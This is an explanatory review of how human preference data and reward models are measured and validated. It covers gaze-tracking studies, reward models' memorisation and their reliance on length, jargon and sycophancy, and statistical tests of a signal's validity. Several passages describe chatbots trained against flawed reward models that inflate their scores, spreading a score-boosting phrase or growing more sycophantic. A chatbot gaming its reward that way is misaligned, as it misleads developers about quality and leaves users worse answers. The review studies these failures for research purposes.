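Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked 30 people's eyes while they made their own choices. Each person compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images, taking 11 seconds per pair on average. They looked at both images about equally until roughly a second before they responded, then increasingly at the one they would choose. When they responded, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

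A simple model given only the part of the screen a person had looked at last predicted their choice with 76% accuracy. The other gaze measures alone predicted it with 67.6% accuracy (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 74.0%). Both figures are for people who weren't in the training data.

The last look may reflect the choice more than what led to it, since people may have already decided and still be looking at the winner when they press the key. Earlier research suggests that looking at something can also make people more likely to choose it. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the 67.6% shows a preference developing throughout the decision, but their other measures still include the final second. People looked at the chosen image for a total of 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13 seconds, a difference of only 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rose steadily from 50%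 to 80% during the last second, that second alone could add up to 0.3 seconds to the difference. A stronger test would exclude the final second.

The two studies also found different relations between gaze and preference. In one, people looked longer at the images they chose, while in the other, people spent longer per word on responses that others had rejected. A long look might mean interest when choosing images and difficulty when reading responses, so a reward model shouldn't treat it as approval in both tasks.

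After each choice, people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The shift in gaze before the response didn't differ significantly between these levels, so there is no good evidence that it measures strength of preference. But the number of times people looked back and forth between the images distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for response time and 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer.

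People switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times per second when it was high, so the extra switching wasn't only because uncertain choices took longer. This makes switching a better candidate than the final shift for a signal of preference strength. But confidence isn't the same as strength, because someone can be certain that one image is slightly better. To separate the two, researchers could also ask people how much they would give up to get the image they chose.

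## What do reward models use to predict choices, and what happens when they are optimised?

Developers usually treat a reward model's score as a measure of how good a response is, mainly because people tend to choose the response with the higher score. But people's choices are also related to features such as a response's length and which AI model wrote it, so a reward model can predict those choices fairly well without measuring quality. This matters more once developers train a chatbot to get high scores, because the chatbot then produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly.

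### Pairs a model has seen and pairs it hasn't

Verhoeven and colleagues investigated which features reward models rely on and which choices they memorise. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs of responses, written by 21 AI models and judged by 1,400 people. A second dataset, which the researchers call COMMUNITY, supplied 137,000 pairs, all written by one AI model and judged by about 770 people in India and the United States.

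They made 25 training subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each one, starting from a language model with 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of a person's choices together, so a model tested on an unseen pair had never seen that person's other choices either. For each pair they then calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

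$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair not in training data}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a reward model assigns to the person's actual choice. If $p$ averages 0.95 for models trained on the pair and 0.40 for models that weren't, the memorisation is 0.55. Models trained only on the rest of the data assign a higher probability to the opposite choice on average, so the other models predict this choice correctly only because they were trained on it.

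To explain these results, Verhoeven and colleagues automatically measured 84 features of every response and added the datasets' information about the users and the AI models. They trained a small network to predict from this data how well the reward models would do on each pair. The table shows how much some groups of features influenced the network's predictions, on average.

| Features | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | COMMUNITY, seen pairs | COMMUNITY, unseen pairs |
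|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | (only one AI) | (only one AI) |
| Strength of people's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The reward models' input didn't identify which AI had written a response, but AI models have recognisable styles. The reward models ranked the 21 AIs in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). When someone rejected a response from a usually popular AI, the reward models predicted the choice somewhat less accurately if they had trained on that pair and much less accurately if they hadn't. They were also less accurate when both responses came from the same AI, although such pairs are probably harder to judge because the responses are more alike.

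Length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions about twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The models predicted that the longer and more complex response would win, and tended to memorise the exceptions. In a second analysis, Verhoeven and colleagues used software to find the features instead of choosing them in advance. In PRISM, the winning responses in the most heavily memorised pairs were very short, sometimes a single word. The reward models also predicted that people would prefer responses that did what the user asked, so they had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

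The strength of people's preferences mattered mainly for pairs seen in training. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. The training method may have contributed to this pattern in PRISM, since it used the reported strength of each preference. But the pattern also appears in COMMUNITY, where training didn't use strength.

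### Education or recruitment?

In COMMUNITY, facts about the user had the most influence on unseen pairs, mainly because of the poor predictions for people with at most a secondary education. The table shows how closely education matched recruitment wave:

| Share of COMMUNITY users | At most secondary education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 85% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% |

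To separate education from recruitment, we would need to compare people with the same education in different waves. But 2% of 770 users is about 15 people, and 1% is about eight, too few for a reliable comparison.

Neither variable was an input to the reward models, which could only have inferred them from people's prompts and choices. The models may also have inferred neither, and the second-wave users may simply have chosen less consistently. Memorisation is high for random choices too, because a model can learn each one individually but can't predict it from the rest of the data. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that all their findings are associations and don't establish what causes the reward models' behaviour.

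A scaled-down version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave results for individual pairs that correlated strongly with those from the smaller model. The same groups of features also mattered most. However, the detailed comparison is for PRISM, so it does little to confirm the finding about recruitment, and a 3-billion-parameter model is still small.

### Changing one feature at a time

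Experiments can separate features that usually occur together. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with the user. For each feature they took 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each:

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer to add more of the feature, for example more jargon.
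3. It rewrote the new version to take the feature out again.

They compared the second version with the third. Both had been rewritten, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. Four reward models scored every pair, and three people judged each one.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They scored the answer with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models also favoured vague answers much more often than people did. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the majority choice of the three people on 39.4% of pairs.

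Some of that disagreement is noise in the human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Average agreement on the length pairs was 71.9%, so about five in six pairs were decided two to one. Another three people might easily have reached a different verdict on many of those pairs. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the difference in overall rates, because random votes would pull people's rate towards 50%, and their rate was 33.7%.

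The results for jargon show how a feature can predict choices without being something people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people preferred that response 54.4% of the time, so a model could predict those choices slightly better by favouring jargon. In the controlled pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people usually rejected it. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and annotators also differed. But a likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary data often comes with expertise or detail that people like.

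A reward model can also match people's overall rate for the wrong reasons. The reward models and people preferred sycophantic answers about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. (Language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges were much worse on the overall rate. They preferred the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.)

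Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the losing response had the unwanted feature. This cut the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but hardly changed the models' average scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better response. Two reward models can therefore have almost the same accuracy while treating jargon and vagueness very differently.

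### Nineteen named outputs

Another approach is to build a reward model whose score comes with an explanation. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a model with 19 outputs, each trained to predict one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. A second network uses the prompt to set each output's weight in the final score. Ideally, a developer could see if, say, 60% of a response's score came from its length, and correct this.

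ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on, but the gain is for the whole system, not its separate outputs.

An informal audit posted online tested each of the 19 outputs separately. On 800 pairs from a general dataset of human choices, only one output met the audit's standard for validity, which included scoring the preferred response higher at least 65% of the time. On two more structured datasets, 17 and 18 outputs met it. The audit wrongly described the first result as only one output predicting above chance. Another output was right 61.3% of the time, which is very unlikely to be luck with 800 pairs.

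A low score in this test also doesn't show that an output is a bad measure. The verbosity output favoured the preferred response only 39% of the time on the general dataset, but it favoured the more verbose response 95% of the time on pairs selected to differ in verbosity and little else. Even a perfect measure of verbosity would predict choices badly wherever people often preferred the shorter response, so the change in score reflects the choice of pairs more than the quality of the measure.

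A more basic problem is that the audit seems to have given some of the model's outputs the wrong names. It called the one output that passed on the general dataset "readability", and called others "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness". The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, lists none of the last four, and its only readability output is for computer code. The audit's accuracy figures couldn't have revealed this, because they don't depend on the names. The verbosity result is more believable, since the model does have a verbosity output.

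Wang and colleagues also found that most of the outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others, choosing each multiple to make the correlation zero on the UltraFeedback dataset. The correlation may not be zero on the responses that a chatbot writes after training to maximise the score.

### From predicting responses to producing them

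In a common form of training, the chatbot earns reward for high scores and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best possible result has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi^{*}(y \mid x)$ is the probability after optimisation.
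- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\beta$ sets the penalty for change. A smaller $\beta$ allows stronger optimisation.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses contains a phrase that wrongly adds 10 points to the score, all other responses score the same, and $\beta = 1$. The phrase appears in only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs, so the error has almost no effect on the reward model's accuracy. But optimisation multiplies the relative probability of these responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the phrase appears in 96% of responses after training.

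Accuracy doesn't indicate how strong this effect will be either. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of responses, so accuracy stays the same, but it has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$.

### Four outcomes that look the same in an audit

Developers often correct a reward model's bias towards length and then check the corrected model on a fixed dataset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check can't establish that the correction worked. Training still optimises the chatbot for high scores after length is removed from the score, so it may push the chatbot towards another feature that the reward model favours, which the paper calls reward bias substitution.

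They prove that the following outcomes can all produce identical results on the audit data:

- The correction improves the chatbot without making another bias worse.
- It improves the chatbot overall but shifts another bias.
- It shifts another bias and makes the chatbot no better, or worse.
- It overcorrects, making the chatbot worse without shifting another bias.

The idea of the proof is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose a reward model's score is quality plus length plus confidence, while people care only about quality. A developer removes length, leaving quality plus confidence. The starting model's responses vary in all three features, which follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and $\beta = 1$. Rewarding a feature then also shifts every feature correlated with it, in proportion to the correlation. Removing length from the score therefore changes the optimised chatbot's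 averages like this:

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\text{Corr}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}) \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\text{Corr}(\text{length}, \text{quality})$$

These correlations are among the starting model's own responses, and they can differ from one starting model to another:

| Corr(length, confidence) | Corr(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
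|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The original reward model, the corrected reward model and the audit data are the same in every row, so the audit scores are the same. Knowing the true quality of every response in the audit data wouldn't help the auditor. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and the audit data don't come from those models.

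The proof would no longer apply if the auditor collected responses from the model that the developer was about to train, because the correlations would then be visible. In this simple example, they would be enough to predict the outcome. Training is harder to predict in practice, but such an audit would still be more informative than one that used data from elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues note that standard reward model benchmarks use data from elsewhere. They also prove that measuring true quality and the other biases in the chatbot's responses after optimisation is enough to tell the four outcomes apart.

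### A length penalty that shortened responses

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with an existing reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and trained the chatbot four times with each penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
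| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | No change | No change |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked, although the chatbot had become much less accurate on open-ended questions and its stated confidence less informative. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

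The evidence that the pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may have lowered accuracy more directly, for example by discouraging the chatbot from working through a question before answering. In that case, much of the harm would come from overcorrecting for length rather than from substituting confidence for it. The practical problem for a developer is the same, because the checks on length and MMLU would not detect the harm in either case.

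Correlated features also don't always change together in training. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the chatbot gave in to users, although this correlation suggested that it might encourage sycophancy.

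### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published method that adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. They applied it to five reward models and used each one to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. On one set of prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But that correlation pooled responses to all prompts, while a reward model picks among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlations for the four strongest reward models were now negative, and three were larger in size than the original ones. The adjustment had replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones. On a set of mathematics problems, all five reward models still favoured longer responses, and the four strongest did so more than before. The quality of the selected responses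 improved in some cases and worsened in others.

They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

| Evidence about the optimised model | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True quality rose, but without the necessary measurements of other biases | 12 |
| No measurement of true quality after optimisation | 13 |

None of the 30 works reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting another, though some of the corrections may well have worked. Two of the five failures in the first row come from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues, and one of those two methods still improved quality for four of the five reward models. The most common problem was missing evidence. For example, none of the works measured confidence after optimisation, even though penalising length tends to discourage hedging.

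### When length is part of what people want

Lamparth and colleagues accept that length isn't always a bias, since a longer answer can be more complete and people may want a complete answer. They treat a feature as spurious only if it has no relation to true quality once the other features are known, and they expect length often to be related to quality even then.

Suppose that the value of an answer that is $x$ hundred words long is $x - x^2/8$. The value rises until the answer reaches 400 words and then falls. If a dataset contains only answers of 100 to 300 words, the longer answer is always better, and a reward model that scores only length will predict every preference correctly. Length is part of quality over this range, so a developer who removed it from the score would be removing something people want. But a chatbot trained to maximise length might write 1,000 words, and that answer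 would be worth −2.5, compared with 0.875 for an answer of 100 words.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results also suggest that corrections to reward models should depend on what people prefer. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, so there was no excess to correct. When the researchers trained the models to favour structure less, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had initially favoured sycophancy slightly less often than people did, and training them to favour it less raised disagreement from 40.6% to 44.4%. Neither increase was statistically significant.

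The influence of which AI wrote a response may also be partly legitimate. People preferred some of the 21 AI models in PRISM to others, and the styles of the preferred models may indicate better answers. But style becomes a less reliable sign of quality when a chatbot can copy it without giving better answers. To find out how much of the preference is for style alone, researchers could rewrite a weaker AI's answers in a stronger AI's style and see whether people's choices change as much as the reward model's scores.

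If people choose the answer that agrees with them half the time, a reward model that favours the agreeing answer in those same pairs has predicted their choices correctly. Whether a developer should train a chatbot to agree that often depends on the intended construct, which could be what people choose in the moment or what they would want from an adviser. Even perfect accuracy on the recorded choices would not show which of these is intended.

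## How much should a predictive gain change our minds?

A predictive gain is some evidence that the signal measures the construct, since that is one of many possible explanations for the gain. The evidence is weaker the more often a signal that measures something else would also have improved the predictions.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that a signal is valid, meaning that it mainly measures its construct, and let $G$ be the observation of a gain:

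$$\frac{P(V \mid G)}{P(\text{not } V \mid G)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(G \mid V)}{P(G \mid \text{not } V)}$$

The left side is the odds that the signal is valid after we have seen the gain. The first fraction on the right is the odds before we saw it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If it is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind.

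### A worked example

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 signals of strength of preference, and 30% are valid. Valid signals improve predictions 90% of the time, and invalid ones 60% of the time. The researchers then run a different kind of test on the signals that improved predictions, such as checking whether people pay more for the options they supposedly prefer strongly. Valid signals pass this test 80% of the time, and invalid ones 10% of the time.

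| | Valid signals | Invalid signals | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Improve predictions | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Also pass the payment test | 216 | 42 | 84% |

The predictive gain has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it raises the belief that the signal measures the intended construct from 30% to 39%. Passing the payment test has a ratio of 8 and raises the belief from 39% to 84%. If the signal improved predictions but failed the payment test, the belief would fall to 12.5%.

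This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that an invalid signal that passes one is no more likely to pass the other. A second gain on more data from the same company wouldn't be independent of the first, because whatever produced the first gain is probably still there. If 265 of the 270 valid signals and 400 of the 420 invalid ones improved predictions again, the share of valid signals among those that passed would rise only from 39% to 40%.

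The assumption most worth questioning is that 60% of invalid signals improve predictions. There are good reasons to think the figure is high. Westfall and Yarkoni showed that noise in a control variable is often enough to produce a gain, and shortcuts and leakage can also produce one. If only 10% of invalid signals improved predictions, a gain should raise our belief that a signal is valid from 30% to 79%.

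Psychological variables tend to be at least slightly related to each other. In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) describe most causal networks in the field as dense and full of small influences, which Paul Meehl called the "crud factor". Meehl's *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) argues that significance tests of correlations predicted by weak theories are very hard to interpret, because several large distortions, whose exact sizes are unknown, pull the results in opposite directions.

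With enough data, almost every signal that is at all related to the choices will produce a statistically significant gain. The probability of a significant gain then approaches 100% for both valid and invalid signals, so the likelihood ratio approaches 1. A significant gain in ten million comparisons can therefore be weaker evidence of validity than a significant gain in a thousand. The larger sample is still better because it gives a more precise estimate of the size of the gain, which a theory may predict.

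### What makes a gain more informative

A gain is stronger evidence when an invalid signal would have been unlikely to produce it. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) argues that a theory earns credit by predicting what would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false. *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes Karl Popper on one example, the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had predicted how starlight would bend, and his theory was incompatible with the results everyone before him would have expected. Predicting that an added column will lower the loss is much safer, because an invalid signal could lower it too.

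A researcher can make the test riskier by predicting when the signal will help most. If response time measures strength of preference, it should help most when the options are short, because reading then takes up little of the recorded time. If it measures reading speed, it should probably help most when the options are long. Suppose a valid signal would show a gain with the first pattern 60% of the time, and an invalid signal 10% of the time. Finding that pattern would raise a 30% belief that the signal is valid to 72%.

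The researcher has to write the prediction down before looking at the results, because someone who divides the data in enough ways will probably find a pattern that seems consistent with a valid signal.

Predicting two criteria can also reveal more than predicting one. Yarkoni and Westfall describe an experiment in which 20 people studied a set of faces and then tried to recognise them an hour later in a brain scanner. A model used the scans to predict whether people thought that they recognised a face, with up to 90% accuracy. But it couldn't consistently predict better than chance whether they had really seen the face before. With only the first result, someone might have called the scan a measure of memory and offered it to a court. The second result suggests that the scan measured people's belief that they remembered. (The sample was small, so a better model might still find a trace of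 the real memory.)

A predictive gain is also stronger evidence when the model already includes strong rival variables. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a study of 692 adolescents that used genetic, behavioural and brain data from age 14 to predict binge drinking at age 16. The model was right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for chance. But smoking at age 14 correlated 0.75 with later binge drinking, and the researchers had left it out of the model because it was too powerful. A clinician could have predicted binge drinking almost as well by asking the adolescents whether they smoked.

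In the worked example, suppose the model already includes good measures of reading speed, text length and each annotator's habits. Then perhaps only 20% of invalid signals will improve its predictions, instead of 60%. The share of valid signals that do so will also fall, perhaps from 90% to 70%, because the existing measures already capture some of what those signals would have added. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.5, so a predictive gain now raises the probability that the signal is valid from 30% to 60%. This improvement depends on how accurate the existing measures are, since noise in them pushes the 20% back up.

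Success in a new population is stronger evidence than success on held-out data from the old one, because a confound in the old population would have to recur in the new one to explain the result. The evidence is most convincing when the new people come through a different recruiter, read different instructions and use a different interface. Even then, a confound such as age may have the same relation to the choices in both populations.

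### Why a signal can be valid and add nothing

By the same rule, a missing gain is evidence against validity only if a valid signal would probably have produced one. In the worked example, valid signals fail to improve predictions 10% of the time and invalid ones 40% of the time, so finding no gain would lower the belief that the signal is valid from 30% to about 10%. But that assumes the model doesn't already contain most of the information a valid signal would add. If it does, valid signals might fail 30% of the time, and finding no gain would lower the belief only to 24%.

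Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives a real example of redundancy by re-analysing data on whether 155 patients with hepatitis survived. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, picked out two of the 19 variables as important, numbers 12 and 17. Each alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and both together did no better. Whichever variable is added to the model second therefore looks worthless, although on its own it predicts survival as well as the first.

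A predictive gain can be small because there is little left to predict. Hunsley and Meyer report the psychologist Anne Anastasi's warning that even a valid test usually adds very little when the outcome is very rare or very common. If 98% of annotators choose the same response, a model that always predicts this percentage has an average loss of 0.098 nats. No signal can lower the loss by more than that, however well it measures strength of preference.

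A small dataset can also hide a real contribution. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is systematic error from using the wrong model, and variance is error from estimating the model with limited data. Suppose we are predicting a rating whose noise has a variance of 1. A signal that also has a variance of 1, and is unrelated to the other inputs, has a true effect of 0.05. Leaving the signal out adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the expected squared error through bias. Including it adds about $1/n$ through variance, because we have to estimate its effect from $n$ observations. With 100 observations this is 0.01, so the model predicts better without the signal even though the effect is real. Including the signal improves prediction only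 above about 400 observations.

### The case for caring only about prediction

Many people who use a signal don't need to know what it measures. As a consultant, Breiman worked on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to know whether compounds contained chlorine. Trained chemists could work this out from a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments), but the agency tested thousands of compounds a year and couldn't afford enough chemists. Breiman's team built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. If one of the questions had worked but no chemist understood why, the agency would still have had no reason to remove it.

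Even missing values can be useful for prediction. Shmueli points out that gaps in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud, although statisticians who want to explain something usually treat missing values as a nuisance. Similarly, Hunsley and Meyer note that a clinic may welcome a test that predicts better than the old one, even if the only reason is that it is more reliable.

Testing predictions is also useful to researchers who want explanations. Yarkoni and Westfall consider a sample of 50 people and 20 predictors that are unrelated to each other, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. On average, a regression will seem to explain 45% of the variance, but the fitted model will explain only 2% in new people. They argue that psychology has produced many intricate theories with little or no known ability to predict behaviour, and that researchers would learn more,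 even about causes, if they tested predictions on new data.

Shmueli adds that researchers can use predictive models to find new hypotheses, compare measures of a construct and assess how predictable an outcome is. If a complex model predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory is probably missing something.

Breiman goes further and argues that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust the variables it picks out. In the hepatitis data, always predicting survival would have been wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and failed to pick out variables 12 and 17, while random forests were wrong only 12.3% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust explanations from models that predict badly.

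Good prediction is a weak reason to trust a model's explanation, because many different models may predict equally well. Breiman calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Choosing five variables from 30 gives about 140,000 possible combinations, and often many of the resulting models have nearly the same error but imply that different variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

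Yarkoni and Westfall's enthusiasm for prediction is consistent with their warning, a year earlier, that most claims of incremental validity lacked adequate evidence. The warning was about conclusions about constructs, and they noted that researchers could avoid the problem by not drawing such conclusions. In the later article they cite the warning and say that a focus on prediction "cannot solve such problems", though it may make researchers more careful when they see very different models predict equally well. They still regard randomised experiments as the best evidence about causes.

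### When prediction is enough

Suppose a chatbot company wants to forecast how many users will press "regenerate" tomorrow, so that it can reserve enough computers. It adds a column called "frustration", calculated from how fast people type, and the forecasts improve. The column may really distinguish people on phones from people on laptops, but the company saves the same amount of money either way. It can rely on predictive evidence alone under these conditions:

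- The criterion is the outcome that the company cares about. Here it is, because each press uses computing power.
- The signal will be available in time. Shmueli's example is that the barrel may help to explain a wine's quality, but nobody can use it in a forecast while the grapes are still on the vine.
- The users and the product stay much the same, or the company checks the forecasts regularly and updates the model.
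- The company doesn't use the column for anything that depends on its being a measure of frustration.

In a comment published with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox accepts that a purely empirical model may be best for tasks like this one, and gives short-term economic and real-time flood forecasts as examples. Another commentator, Brad Efron, says the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient".

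The company would need other evidence to explain *why* people press "regenerate". They might be frustrated, or phone screens might make long answers hard to read. Both explanations are compatible with the same forecasts, but they would lead to different improvements to the product.

It would also need other evidence before using the column in new conditions. If the chatbot launches in a country where nearly everyone uses a phone, typing speed may no longer distinguish people who regenerate from those who don't. Cox points out that we often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-ray use by 10%. Breiman agrees that such predictions are risky without some understanding of the underlying process.

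Intervening on the signal is even riskier. If the company redesigns the keyboard to make people type "calmly", the column will show less frustration, but people may regenerate just as often. Training a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score is the same kind of intervention and can raise the score without improving the responses.

Finally, the company might use the column's name to justify a decision, for example to give "frustrated" users faster access to human support. If the column mainly identifies phone users, people on phones will get help sooner whether or not they are frustrated. Accurate forecasts of regeneration don't justify the decision on either the causal view of validity or Kane's.

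If the column turns out not to measure frustration, the company doesn't have to delete it. The company could rename it "typing speed" and keep using it to make the same forecasts.

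## Which checks can be run on data already collected?

A company that wants to keep calling a column "frustration" or "values" needs evidence against other explanations for the column's predictive gain. It can get some of that evidence from data it already has.

Suppose a company has 40 annotators, each of whom compares 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses and writes a short explanation of every choice. A language model gives each explanation a "reflection score" from 0 to 10, to two decimal places. The company claims the score measures considered judgment, meaning how carefully the annotator weighed that particular pair. Adding the score to a preference model lowers the loss on held-out choices from 0.640 to 0.620. The company plans to give judgments with high scores more weight in training, which makes sense only if the score measures care.

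### A fair baseline

The model with the score could have a lower loss because it has an extra input or because its developers spent more time tuning it. To test this, the company can give both models the same architecture, training time and number of tuning attempts, and give the baseline an extra input of noise. An easy way to make the noise is to shuffle the scores across the whole dataset, then train a new model on them. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this keeps the number of inputs the same.

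Many researchers shuffle a column and run the existing model on the result instead of retraining it. Hooker and Mentch argue that this can be highly misleading when inputs are related. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in data that also include sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contained no such cases, so the predictions may be bad enough to make pregnancy look more important than it is. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) extends this criticism to newer measures of importance, including the popular SHAP.

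A related check measures how much a model could learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes, small models that predict something about a word, such as its part of speech, from the numbers a language model computes for it. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising:

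| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| More flexible | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence that the language model represents parts of speech. Some researchers have criticized selectivity as a measure. The prompting method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in that study, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite.

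In the example, the model trained on shuffled reflection scores has a loss of 0.640, so neither the extra input nor the tuning explains the gain. The real scores must contain some information about the choices, but it could be information about the annotator or the prompt rather than the annotator's care.

### New annotators, prompts and batches

With a random split, the score may just help the model identify annotators who also appear in the training data. If one annotator pastes in "more helpful and accurate" after most choices, and that text always scores 6.37, the model can learn to associate 6.37 with that person's preference for long answers.

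Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this problem identity confounding. They took voice recordings made on phones by people with and without Parkinson's disease and shuffled the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new diagnosis. They then trained models to predict the shuffled diagnoses. With 22 people, the AUC on held-out recordings centred on 0.95, which the models could only have achieved by recognising individuals. A model trained on the real diagnoses did no better, so it had apparently learned little or nothing about the disease.

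The company can run the same test by tossing a coin to label each annotator A or B, then training a model to predict the label from the reflection score. If the model is right much more than 50% of the time on held-out judgments, the score contains information about who the annotator is.

The company should also put all of an annotator's judgments in either the training set or the test set. Adding the score then lowers the loss on new annotators only from 0.640 to 0.638, a tenth of the original gain. Orlikowski and colleagues saw a similar drop in the gain from demographic attributes. Splitting by prompt instead leaves the full gain of 0.020, so the model isn't using the score to recognise prompts.

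Splitting the data by collection batch tests whether the gain depends on one set of instructions, one recruiter or one screen layout. Suppose the company recruited 20 annotators in each of two waves, and including the score in a model trained on the first wave doesn't improve its predictions on the second. That result is hard to interpret because the split also separates the annotators and halves the training data.

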